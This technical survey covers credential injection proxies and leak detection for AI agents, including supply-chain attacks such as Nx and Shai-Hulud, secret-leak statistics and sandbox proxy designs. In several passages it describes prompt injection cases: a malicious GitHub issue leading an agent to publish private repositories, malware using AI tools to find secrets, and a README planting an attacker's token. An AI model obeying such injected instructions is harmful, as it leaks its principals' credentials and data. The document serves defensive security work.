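# Credential injection at the host boundary and leak detection for AI agents

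## Why credentials held by an agent get stolen

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses each step. It reads a task, calls a tool (such as a web request, shell command or database query), reads the result and chooses the next step. Many of these tools belong to outside services that require authentication, so the agent needs credentials such as API keys, access tokens, passwords or private keys. Credential injection at the host boundary lets the agent use a credential without holding it, because a trusted component adds the credential to each request after the request leaves the agent's process. Leak detection complements this by scanning requests and responses for secrets that should not be in them. Both measures respond to the usual arrangement, in which the agent holds the credentials itself.

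### How an agent comes to hold a key

Usually nobody issues credentials to an agent. Instead, as *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes, it inherits whatever credentials are already in the developer's environment, such as an SSH key, a GitHub access token, a cloud login profile, or a publishing token for npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages). Some of these are files. Others are environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to every program it starts. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) adds forwarded sockets, which let a program use an SSH key stored elsewhere.

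A newer route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that connects LLM applications to tools through programs called MCP servers. A server that connects to GitLab, for example, needs a GitLab credential. According to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, most servers get their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which the host application often fills from a configuration file. Some users paste the credential directly into the chat.

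Nearly all of these are bearer credentials, secrets that work for anyone who has them because the service checks only the string, not who sent it. An SSH private key isn't normally sent over the network, but a thief who copies the key file is in much the same position. Jin and colleagues point out that possession is hard to pin down when a model is involved, since a model can re-encode a key, paraphrase it, or put it in a tool parameter or a log.

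Agent code, meaning the model-controlled process and everything it starts, loses credentials in two main ways. One is prompt injection. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so text that a stranger puts in a web page, bug report or README file can redirect the agent. In 2025, a malicious GitHub issue led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories.

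A malicious dependency can also steal credentials, without having to persuade the model to do anything. Software projects pull in third-party packages, often hundreds of them, and a package can run code while it installs, with the privileges of whoever installed it. That code can read the same variables and files as the agent. Ganesan adds that an agent's own safeguards do not observe what its subprocesses do, so they are of little use here.

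### A pasted key in five stages

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the exposure of an agent's key into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues work at Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault. The five stages are a useful model of how keys get exposed, rather than a measurement.

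A developer might paste a GitHub token into a chat and ask the agent to tidy up a repository. This introduces the credential to the agent, as would putting it in a prompt template, a notebook or an MCP configuration file. The token starts to propagate before the agent first calls GitHub, because it is already in the model's context and the saved conversation. Ordinary software may then copy it into execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, code that the model writes, and the error message when that code fails. Several of these systems are designed to store data and retrieve it later.

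The trigger is whatever exposes one of the copies or causes it to be misused, such as a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or a mistake by the model. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection in which none proved robust, so it seems unwise to assume this stage will never happen. In the execution stage, the wrong person uses the token and can do whatever its scope allows, which may include writing and deleting data. In the persistence stage, the token keeps working from any machine, long after the developer has closed the chat, until it expires or someone revokes it.

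Kenney and colleagues conclude that a design can eliminate the first two stages by never letting a reusable secret into the model's context or the agent's runtime, but that this does not by itself deal with the last two, execution and persistence. They are plainly right about execution, since an agent without a key can still ask for a destructive action that the key permits. But they may understate the benefit for persistence. A thief cannot replay a token that the agent never had, and the researchers' own rating of the replay threat drops from 20 to 8 (on a 25-point scale of expert judgement) once a vault holds the key.

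The chain also describes prompt injection better than it describes malicious packages. A malicious package can read a token directly from a file, without using conversation histories or misleading a model. The largest documented thefts happened this way, with a single step from introduction to theft.

### Nx and Shai-Hulud

Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, is installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it to npm, where they stayed available for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's post-mortem, traces the break-in to an automated workflow that ran with the repository's own permissions and treated the title of an outsider's pull request as part of a command. The attackers used that workflow to reach another one, which held the project's npm publishing token. The attack on users therefore began with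 a bearer credential that untrusted text could reach. Nx has since stopped using the token. Its build pipeline now proves its identity to npm directly, and a person has to approve each release with a second factor.

After installation, the malicious versions ran a script on users' machines. It collected secrets, tried to use locally installed AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help find them, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that sells secret scanning, analysed the uploads and found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid. At least one secret appeared in each of 1,079 repositories. The usual summary gives this figure as the number of machines, which is correct only if each machine uploaded once.

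Two days later, the attackers were still able to use the stolen GitHub tokens, and in a second round they made 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in those repositories, 11,168 of them valid.

The attackers had less success using AI tools. Of 366 systems where the script targeted such a tool, 95 produced the file listing it asked for. That is about one in four, which is too high a rate to justify leaving keys unprotected. GitGuardian attributes much of the shortfall to models refusing, and some did refuse explicitly, but other tools may just have failed to run.

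Shai-Hulud, which appeared a few weeks later, is a worm, meaning it spreads by itself. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that the first wave compromised over 500 packages. The malware looked for GitHub tokens and for API keys to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It also logged in to npm as the compromised developer and published infected versions of other packages, whose users became the next victims. A second wave hit almost 500 packages in November 2025, according to NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a New Zealand government alert.

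ITPro's *Shai-Hulud* reports that the group behind the worm published its source code in May 2026 and that new variants followed. One struck on 4 August 2026 through the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counts over 400 infected packages and describes a collector that targets credentials for Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Gemini tools as well as cloud keys. GitGuardian found that this variant searches 469 locations for secrets. Earlier variants searched 189, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

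The worm could republish packages only where it found an npm token that had write permission and bypassed two-factor authentication. Elastic Security Labs advises developers to avoid such tokens, wait before adopting new package versions, and upgrade to npm 12, which blocks the install-time hook this variant used.

None of this required an agent, but it matters for agents because their code runs on the same machines, reads the same files and may well install packages as part of its job. It also shows a limit of sandboxing. On 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious release of the software kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolation. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's account, notes that the code ran when a developer installed the kit, on the developer's own machine or build server, outside the sandbox. Isolating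 the agent therefore did not protect keys stored on the machine where the kit was installed.

### How many keys are exposed

GitGuardian (2026) examined data from 6,943 machines compromised in the second Shai-Hulud wave and found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each on average. The secrets were spread very unevenly across machines. According to the breakdown in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), 3,869 machines held at most ten secrets, while 405 held more than a hundred. Build servers made up 59% of the machines.

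In the same report, GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, a rise of 34%. This is a vendor's count, made with its own detectors. The 34% is measured from a 2024 figure of about 21 million, but GitGuardian had earlier published 23,770,171 for that year, the number that Kenney and colleagues quote, and against that the rise is about 21%. Commits also grew by 43%, so on GitGuardian's figures the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Leaked keys for AI services rose 81%, to 1,275,105. Commits made with the coding agent Claude Code contained secrets at a rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits, though GitGuardian cautions that people decide what to accept and push.

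More worrying than any of these, to my mind the way a defender should read them, is how long a leak stays useful.

 Of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

For MCP there are several counts, and they measure different things:

- GitGuardian, again as a vendor, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed 2,117 as valid. That is a floor, because many kinds of secret have no automatic validity check.
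- Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a count by the security vendor Astrix, covers 5,205 open-source repositories. About 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard through which a user grants an application limited access. An LLM extracted all this from README files, and it could not classify the credentials of 26.4% of the servers.
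- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, an academic study, probed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% demanded no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% took a static token or key.

The OAuth shares of 8.5% and 30.45% probably don't contradict each other, because Skverer mostly examined what a server needs to reach the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues examined what a remote server requires from the client in front of it. Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), an academic scan of 10,655 MCP servers, confirmed cases in which the servers' own code leaked bearer tokens and passed API keys to places where they did not belong.

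### What an HTTPS request carries

A stolen key is useful because of where it goes in a request. Every defence in this field acts on some part of that request. Suppose an agent's code needs to send a message to a service at api.example.com.

The client first uses DNS to look up the numerical network address for the server's name. It then connects to that address and opens a TLS session, the encryption layer used by HTTPS. Because one address may host many sites, the client's opening message includes the name of the server it is trying to reach. The server answers with a certificate, and the client checks that the certificate covers that name and comes from an authority it trusts. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the rest of the session.

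The client then sends the HTTP request, which consists of a method, a path, headers and usually a body. The Host header (or an equivalent field in newer versions of HTTP) names the site again. The Authorization header typically contains the word "Bearer" followed by the key. Some services take the key elsewhere. For example, the economic-data service that Kenney and colleagues tested takes it as a parameter in the web address.

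| Part of the exchange | Example | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup | api.example.com | Visible, unless the client encrypts its lookups | Same |
| Network address and port | 203.0.113.7, port 443 | Visible | Visible |
| TLS server name | api.example.com | Visible, unless the client encrypts its opening message | Visible |
| Method and path | POST /v1/messages | Hidden | Visible |
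| Host header | api.example.com | Hidden | Visible |
| Authorization header | Bearer, then the key | Hidden | Visible |
| Body | The message text | Hidden | Visible |

The destination's name appears in the DNS lookup, the TLS handshake and the Host header. Normal client software puts the same name in all three, but the client sets each one separately, and an observer who cannot decrypt the traffic cannot compare the Host header with the other two.

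An observer of the encrypted traffic also learns its timing and rough size, but little else. A program that only relays the encrypted bytes can allow or refuse a connection based on its destination. To read or change the Authorization header, a program must be an endpoint of the encryption, so the client must either send it the request unencrypted or accept its certificate in place of the service's.

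## What credential injection at the host boundary is

Credential injection relies on a trusted component that carries out agent code's requests to the outside. This component can change a request's Authorization header, so it can also supply one. The host boundary is the line between the agent code and this component.

Credential injection is better defined by properties that someone can test, because the name alone doesn't tell a buyer much. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* uses "secret injection" for any arrangement in which a sandbox (a confined environment for untrusted code) starts with few or no credentials and receives only those its current task needs. NVIDIA would prefer a mechanism that the agent can't access directly, but a sandbox that gives the agent two keys instead of twenty would also fit the description.

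### Three testable properties

Kenney and colleagues list properties that an evaluator can check from inside the sandbox without special access. Three of them are enough to define the design.

Non-observability means that agent code cannot find the credential anywhere it can read, including its environment variables, its files and the requests it prepares. Origin binding means that the trusted component attaches the credential only to requests for the credential's declared server, called the bound host.

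The remaining property is that the agent has no ambient identity, meaning no other credential within reach that would serve an attacker as well. The problem usually arises on cloud machines, where a program can often request a token in the machine's name from a fixed local address, the metadata endpoint, without a password. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company in which the agents hold no keys. Yet the allowlist (the list of permitted destinations) for the agents that audit the others includes Google Cloud's metadata endpoint. Unless something restricts what that endpoint returns, an auditing agent can obtain a cloud identity without using the component that guards the keys.

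Kenney and colleagues also include central management of each credential's status and scope. This makes revoking a key easier, but a system without it can still keep the key from the agent, so it is better to treat it as a benefit than as part of the definition.

None of the three properties limits what agent code does with a key through the trusted component, so destructive requests remain possible.

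### Arrangements that look similar

Telling a model to keep a key secret does not protect the key, because the key is already in the model's context and persuasive text can get the model to drop the rule. Such text has no effect on a network filter. Kenney and colleagues say that a model cannot be trusted as an enforcement point. Maiti's four-layer design includes written rules against obeying injected instructions, and Maiti calls that layer the most brittle.

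A secrets manager is a server that stores credentials and releases them to programs that prove their identity. It keeps credentials out of source code and configuration files. But if agent code fetches a credential, it then holds that credential, and a malicious package running beside it may be able to read it.

Short-lived tokens are harder to distinguish from credential injection. NVIDIA suggests a broker, a trusted component that in this case issues such tokens on demand so that long-lived ones needn't be stored in environment variables. A thief still gets a working credential, but for less time. The Nx malware collected and uploaded secrets in one run of a script, so a token with an hour left could still have worked when the attacker received it. The two measures combine well, because a trusted component can inject short-lived tokens as easily as permanent keys.

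The technique closest to injection is a redaction proxy, which also swaps secrets for stand-ins but protects them from the model provider rather than from the agent. OVHcloud's *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy* describes an internal tool called Pookie that sits between an AI tool and the model provider. If the agent reads a note containing a server's password, Pookie replaces the password with a numbered label before the prompt is sent, then puts the real value back into the model's answer. Each value keeps the same label throughout a session, so the model can still tell two servers apart.

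The model provider never sees the password, but the agent's own process always has it. If an injected instruction led the model to write a command that sends the label to a stranger, Pookie would replace the label with the real password before the agent ran the command. OVHcloud acknowledges that the proxy trusts the AI tool and "isn't a cage for a rogue agent".

| Arrangement | What agent code holds | What a thief gains by copying it |
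|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the key secret | The real key | Access until someone revokes the key |
| Fetching from a secrets manager | The real key, once fetched | The same |
| Short-lived token | A real token | Access until the token expires |
| Redaction proxy | The real key | Access until someone revokes the key |
| Credential injection | No credential, or a stand-in | Nothing that works at the service itself |

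### Older systems that let programs use keys they could not copy

The idea of letting a program use a key without having it is at least thirty years old. Early versions of SSH, the standard way to log in to remote machines, included a program called an authentication agent (unrelated to AI agents). Ylonen (1996), in *SSH*, describes it as running on the user's own machine, where it holds the private keys and never gives them out. To verify the user's identity, a server sends a challenge that can only be answered with the private key. The authentication agent can answer it even when the request comes through a long chain of other machines, none of which receives the key.

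The protocol became a formal internet standard only this year. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) specifies that a client names a key and sends data, and the helper returns a signature. Whoever loads a key can set a time limit on it or require the user to confirm each use. According to the security notes published by the IETF, the body responsible for the standard, the helper's main purpose is to stop an attacker from copying a key, but the attacker may still be able to use it without permission. The protocol has no authentication of its own, so a program that can reach the helper can usually request signatures.

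Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, applied the same approach to many protocols at once. *Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) describes a program called factotum that holds a user's keys and handles authentication for other programs. Each key is a secret plus a description of where it applies, such as the protocol, server and user. The designers changed the operating system so that other programs, even those of the same user, could not read factotum's memory, and the system would not write it to disk. An intruder could still have factotum authenticate on the intruder's behalf, so for keys to things like bank accounts, the designers added a setting that makes the user approve each use.

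Hardware key modules enforce the rule in a physical device such as a smart card. PKCS #11 is the common programming interface to them. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* explains that an application has the device perform the cryptographic operation and never sees the private key. RSA Security's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an earlier version of the specification, lets an application mark a key as sensitive or non-extractable, and either mark stops the device from revealing the key's secret parts in plaintext. An application can add these marks later but can't remove them, so a program that takes over the application can't relax the rule.

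This approach works for private keys because the trusted component can prove it holds a key without sending it. A bearer credential has to be sent, since the service expects to receive the string itself. Cox and colleagues met this problem in 2002 with Factotum, which discloses a secret only in the protocol for plaintext passwords, where it hands the password to the program that asked. To keep a bearer credential away from the program, the trusted component has to put it into the outgoing request, which requires a place on the network path. That position also lets the component enforce origin binding. Factotum matched keys to the server that a mail program named, whereas a component that makes the connection itself can refuse to send a key to any server other than the one the key is bound to.

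SSH did something very similar in 1996 in its support for X11, the system that lets a program on a remote machine open windows on the user's screen. X11 programs prove their right to do so with a secret string called a cookie. Ylonen's client generates a random fake cookie as a placeholder and stores it on the remote machine. When a program there connects, the client, which is the trusted side, checks that the fake matches and replaces it with the real cookie. Ylonen used a worthless placeholder because people stayed logged in for months and connected briefly to dozens of machines, and a real cookie left on any of them would have kept working.

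### Where the line can run

Designs differ mainly in what separates agent code from the component that holds the credential.

| Where the trusted component runs | What agent code would have to break | What the separation covers |
|---|---|---|
| The host program around a WebAssembly module | The WebAssembly runtime | Tools compiled to WebAssembly |
| A supervisor process on the same machine | The operating system's separation of processes | Everything the supervisor starts inside the sandbox |
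| A sidecar container | The separation between containers | Everything in the agent's container |
| The host outside a micro-VM | The virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine |
| The platform's network edge | The sandbox, then the provider's own systems | All traffic that leaves through the edge |

WebAssembly is a compact code format whose modules can reach the outside only through functions that the host program provides. In ironclaw, an AI agent published as a Rust package, a tool asks the host to make a web request. According to the project's *wasm sandbox* documentation page, the host checks the destination and which secrets the tool may use, decrypts the secret in memory, adds it to the request, sends the request and scans the response before passing it back. This is one of the cleanest versions of the design because the tool has no network access of its own to misuse. However,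 it doesn't cover shell commands or Python packages that run outside WebAssembly, which coding agents use heavily.

A supervisor can confine an agent that runs as an ordinary program on the same machine by starting it inside an operating-system sandbox and running the injecting proxy outside. NVIDIA favours controls at this level over checks in the agent's own software, because operating-system rules also cover subprocesses that those checks miss. But sandboxed programs share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw could expose the supervisor and its keys.

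A sidecar is a second container that runs beside the main one. In Maiti's design, the agent sends its model requests to a port on its own local address, and the sidecar adds the Anthropic key and forwards them to api.anthropic.com. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. Maiti bases the case for it on an audit on 11 March 2026, which found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file and credential files that any program on the machine could read. Maiti writes that the sidecar eliminates this class of exposure. The reasoning is sound, but the paper's record of a 90-day deployment doesn't test the claim. The record lists the sidecar as part of a target architecture that the company was still moving to, and the latest machines it describes kept credentials in files with tighter permissions. Automated procedures resolved the audit's four serious findings by removing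 keys from start-up files and correcting the permissions. Maiti is also the paper's sole author and a security executive reporting on their own fleet.

Containers normally share a kernel as well. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Micro-VMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. An attacker with full control inside a virtual machine must still break out of it to reach a proxy on the host. Maiti's design uses gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. By Maiti's figures, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. NVIDIA considers gVisor more secure than a shared kernel but possibly less secure than full virtualisation.

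When credentials are injected at the network edge, the platform that runs the sandbox adds them. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) describes this arrangement for Vercel, a cloud company that sells it. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts outgoing traffic and adds credentials to requests for the matching domains. If code in the sandbox has already set a header of the same name, the injected header overwrites it, so the code can't substitute its own credential. The customer has to trust the platform with the keys and, for encrypted requests, with the decrypted traffic.

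For an agent that runs arbitrary commands in the cloud, the best choice seems to be a virtual machine with the proxy outside it, either on the host or at the edge. Ubl and Arora report that few desktop users turn on the sandboxes that coding agents already offer, because the sandboxes can cause compatibility problems. On a laptop, a supervisor running on the same machine would therefore protect more keys than a micro-VM if people used the supervisor but switched the micro-VM off.

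### Hard cases

Some arrangements are difficult to classify, such as a session token that works only at a local proxy. Client libraries often read a service's key from one environment variable and its address from another, so a supervisor can set the first to a random token and the second to the address of its own proxy. The proxy checks the token and replaces it with the real key. nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, calls this a phantom token.

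Agent code can read and use a phantom token. The proxy accepts the token as a credential, but the service would reject it. The arrangement satisfies non-observability because that property concerns the real key. A stolen token is worthless as long as outsiders can't reach the proxy and the token expires with the session. If the proxy listened on an address open to other machines, the token would be an ordinary bearer credential with one extra hop. Requiring the token also stops a local program from using the proxy just because it found the port, a protection the SSH helper's protocol lacks.

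Another awkward case is the harness, the software that assembles prompts, calls the model provider and runs tools. Ubl and Arora would trust a harness as they would any backend service, but not the programs that the model writes. Often both run in the same environment or even the same process, so generated code can read whatever the harness can, including its key for the model provider. A product might inject a GitHub token correctly but leave the model provider key exposed, so the definition has to apply to each credential separately. Even a well-written harness counts as agent code if it shares a process with generated code.

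Putting the harness and the generated code in one sandbox leaves the harness exposed to that code, as Ubl and Arora point out, because the sandbox protects only what is outside it. Injecting the harness's key too would keep the generated code from stealing it, but the code could still run up charges through the proxy. Ubl and Arora recommend running the harness and the generated code in separate virtual machines and injecting whatever credentials the generated code needs.

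Many systems specify the proxy through an environment variable, HTTP_PROXY, which client software honours only by convention. Agent code that ignores it connects directly. This does little direct harm to the secret, since the direct request carries no key and the service rejects it. But the request also bypasses the proxy's other functions, such as enforcing the allowlist and scanning for leaks. A direct route may also lead to the metadata endpoint, and so to an ambient identity. A proxy that agent code can ignore may therefore satisfy non-observability and origin binding and still be a poor defence. Wardyn, a project that runs agents in sandboxes, gives the sandbox no route out except through its proxy. According to the project, an agent that ignores HTTP_PROXY then can't reach anything.

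### Sixteen probes of one product

Kenney and colleagues tested the properties on 27 September 2026 on their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. Agent code names a connector, a stored record of an external service and its credentials, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service. The researchers worked from inside the product's Python sandbox and could not see the vault's internals. They ran one experiment with a connector for GitHub and another with a connector for FRED, an economic-data service, and set the expected result of each probe in advance.

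All 16 probes gave the expected result. The test needed controls because a sandbox with no network connection would leak nothing either. As a positive control, code that held no key called a GitHub address that requires one, and GitHub replied with the identity of the authenticated user. The negative controls checked that the key went nowhere else. Echo services, which send back the headers they receive, returned no Authorization header. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of authentication even while the GitHub connector was attached.

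The search inside the sandbox also found no credentials. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Requests to the Google and Amazon metadata endpoints timed out after six seconds, so the endpoints were unreachable during the run, but the network may not always block them.

The FRED connector didn't work because it was configured to send the key in an Authorization header rather than in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues present this as a useful negative result, since keeping credentials in one place doesn't ensure that each is set up correctly. They scored function and security separately, and the failure does not count against the 16.

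It also weakens the FRED experiment more than they acknowledge. The experiment had no successful call to serve as a positive control, so a vault that injected nothing would have produced the same clean results from the echo services. The evidence for origin binding therefore comes mostly from the GitHub run, which used two echo services and one unrelated API.

The detection method also has a gap. The researchers looked for variable names that suggest a secret and for the distinctive prefixes of common tokens. A FRED key is a string of letters and digits with no such prefix, so they could have missed a copy stored under a name that didn't suggest a secret. A better test would store a made-up secret in the vault and search the sandbox for that exact value.

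Kenney and colleagues report that they ran no repeated trials and did not test OAuth token renewal, MCP sessions or browser tools. They also did not test redirects, in which a server sends the client to another address, or DNS rebinding, in which a server's name starts pointing to a different machine after the proxy has approved it. These omissions matter more for origin binding, because a redirect or rebinding could send a request with a key attached to the wrong place. They also did not test a bound host that an attacker has taken over, which would receive the real key by design.

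## How a proxy adds the credential to a web request

An agent can find out which GitHub account it is using by calling GitHub's API at api.github.com/user, but the request must carry a valid token. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) shows this call working in an open-source sandbox from Cygnux Labs, with the token kept on the host. The agent runs in a micro-VM with no network card. Everything it sends out crosses vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host.

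### One call, step by step

1. Before the VM starts, the operator gives the real token to a program on the host and binds it to api.github.com. Inside the VM, an environment variable called GH holds only a placeholder, "tkbox_GH_" followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.
2. The agent runs curl, a command-line program for web requests, and puts the variable in an Authorization header as it would a real token. Other variables tell curl to use a proxy. Instead of connecting to GitHub itself, curl sends a CONNECT request, which asks a proxy for a tunnel to a named host and port.
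3. A forwarder inside the VM passes the CONNECT request across vsock to the proxy on the host.
4. The proxy looks up the address of api.github.com and checks that it isn't a private address or a cloud metadata endpoint. A separate signing program, which the VM can't reach, approves and records the connection.
5. curl starts TLS through the tunnel. The proxy checks that the server name in curl's opening message is api.github.com, then presents its own certificate for that name. curl accepts it because the VM trusts the authority that issued it.
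6. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token, and sends the request to GitHub over a second TLS connection. On that connection it verifies GitHub's own certificate.
7. GitHub replies as it would to any authenticated client. The proxy removes any copy of the token from the reply and passes the reply back, and curl prints the account name.

Only one line of the request needs to change on the way:

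| Part of the request | From curl to the proxy | From the proxy to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET /user | GET /user |
| Host | api.github.com | api.github.com |
| Authorization | Bearer tkbox_GH_2beffdf8… | Bearer, then the real token |

In Ghosh's demonstration, GitHub returned the account's login name, while printing the variable inside the VM showed only the placeholder. An automated test repeats the exchange with a test server in place of GitHub and confirms that the real value arrives there in the Authorization header. Kenney and colleagues' FRED experiment lacked this positive control. The test and 12 others passed on 26 October 2026. All 13 are the developer's own scripted checks, each covering one representative case, and Ghosh notes that no study has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox with instructions to escape.

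### Setting a header or replacing a placeholder

A proxy can also add the header without any placeholder to replace. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduces outbound Workers, short programs that handle a sandbox's web requests from outside the sandbox, on the same machine. A developer writes a handler for each host that needs a key. When a request for that host arrives, the handler sets a header to the stored secret and sends the request on. With this method, the agent in the GitHub example would send no Authorization header at all, and GitHub would still receive one. (Cloudflare's samples set a header called x-auth-token, so anyone adapting them for GitHub's API has to change the name.)

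Some projects offer both methods. Bashkit, a Rust package for sandboxed scripts, calls them injection and placeholder. Infisical, a company that sells secrets management, calls them header rewrites and secret substitution in the documentation for its Agent Proxy. Its substitution searches the parts of the request that the operator lists, which can include the path, query, headers and body, whereas Tracekit Box searches only one header. The wider search is necessary for services such as Telegram, whose API expects a bot's token in the URL path rather than in a header.

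The two methods differ most when an agent uses several accounts at one host. For example, it might have one GitHub account for reading a company's private code and another for posting public comments. With placeholders, each account has its own, and the agent chooses an account by sending its placeholder. If the proxy chooses the credential by destination, requests for both accounts go to the same host, so it needs some other way to tell them apart.

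Cloudflare's handlers can look up a different key for each sandbox. Infisical's Agent Proxy can also match on the path, which distinguishes between accounts only if they use different paths. When two of its rules match a request equally well, the proxy uses the one whose service name comes first alphabetically. A configuration mistake could therefore send a request under the wrong account without producing an error.

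Placeholders are more convenient here, but they leave the choice of account to code that a prompt injection can redirect. If one account is much more powerful than the other, it seems safer to give each its own sandbox and have the proxy select the account.

Compatibility with unmodified software is a weaker reason to choose placeholders over header rewrites than it first appears. Many clients won't start without a key, and Infisical observes that agents often refuse to attempt a call without one. A placeholder satisfies both, and the operator can choose its format in case the client checks it. But a made-up key works just as well with a header rewrite, because the proxy overwrites it.

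A proxy that searches only for the placeholder's plain text will miss it in HTTP Basic authentication, which Git commonly uses over HTTPS, because the username and password are encoded together in Base64. A proxy that rewrites the header instead doesn't have this problem. Neither method works when the client uses the key to compute a signature, because the client would compute it with the fake key.

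Sometimes the agent's request already carries a working credential. A malicious README might contain an attacker's GitHub token and instructions to upload files with it. The upload goes to a permitted host and doesn't involve the operator's token. A proxy that sets the Authorization header, as Vercel's does, overwrites the attacker's token. The request then runs as the operator's account, which normally can't write to the attacker's private repositories.

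A proxy that replaces placeholders has nothing to replace when a request already contains a credential instead of a placeholder. Ghosh describes checks for Tracekit Box's own placeholders and secrets but none for unfamiliar tokens, and says that the system does not evaluate what an allowed host receives. A proxy can address this by discarding any credential it didn't supply. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, does this for calls to language models. According to NVIDIA, its router strips credentials that come from the sandbox and forwards only approved headers.

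When each sandbox uses one account and the key travels in a header, having the proxy set that header is probably the better default. The agent has nothing to choose, and the proxy replaces whatever value the agent sent. Placeholders are for cases where setting the header won't work, and an Infisical service can use both methods at once.

### Getting traffic to the proxy

The proxy can add a credential only if the request reaches it. The least intrusive way to send requests there is to change the client's base URL, the address it puts in front of every path. Phantom tokens depend on this method, and OpenShell uses it for model calls, which go to an address called inference.local. NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* explains that OpenShell intercepts these calls on the host and handles the connection to the upstream provider there, so the agent never connects to the provider directly.

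Because the client is configured to connect to the proxy, the proxy doesn't have to impersonate another server. However, each client must be configured separately, and some have no setting for this.

A proxy setting covers more programs at once. When Blaxel creates a sandbox, it sets the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY and installs a certificate so that clients trust the proxy. Infisical uses the same variables. These variables work with curl, Git and most software libraries, without changes to the agent's code.

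For an HTTPS site, the client then requests a tunnel, as curl did above. According to the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, encrypting the connection to the proxy is separate from encrypting the connection to the destination. Inside the tunnel, the client still expects to exchange TLS messages with GitHub.

Agent code can ignore a proxy setting, so forced routing redirects its connections to the proxy at the network level. Sandbox0's *API Key Security for AI Agents*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes one version. The sandbox opens an ordinary connection to api.github.com. TPROXY, a Linux feature that can redirect connections to a local program, diverts the connection to a process on the host, which adds the credential.

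Sandbox0 presents this as an improvement on phantom tokens because the agent can't bypass the proxy and holds no fake credential that could be stolen. The lack of a fake credential matters little, since a phantom token is useless away from its proxy.

Sandbox0's more distinctive advantage is that it can authenticate connections that aren't web requests and so have no HTTP header for an ordinary web proxy to change. For Redis, a database, it sends the login command before the client's first command. For MQTT, a messaging protocol used by many connected devices, it fills in the username and password in the opening packet.

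Forced routing covers only the ports and protocols in its rules. HTTP/3 uses UDP, so a rule that redirects only TCP connections misses it. Freestyle, another sandbox provider, rejects UDP traffic on port 443, so clients fall back to an older version of HTTP that the proxy can read.

Cloudflare sends only traffic on ports 80 and 443 through its handlers. The Sandboxes edition of Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* says that the enableInternet setting, which is on by default, controls traffic on other ports. If a developer turns it off, Cloudflare blocks that traffic, except for DNS lookups sent to Cloudflare's own servers.

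Tracekit Box, like Wardyn, configures a proxy and leaves no other route out. This is stronger than redirection because no rule has to anticipate every protocol. However, only HTTP, HTTPS and tunnels to explicitly named ports can get out, so software that needs UDP won't work.

### Decrypting HTTPS at the proxy

Unless the client addresses the proxy by name, the proxy must use TLS interception. It decrypts the client's connection, then encrypts the request again to send it to the destination. The proxy presents the client with a certificate for api.github.com signed by its own certificate authority (CA), which the client must trust.

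Anyone who holds a CA's private key can impersonate any site to the clients that trust that CA. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a design that limits this risk by giving each sandbox a new CA, whose private key stays in a sidecar process and is never shared. A stolen key would affect one sandbox for as long as it runs.

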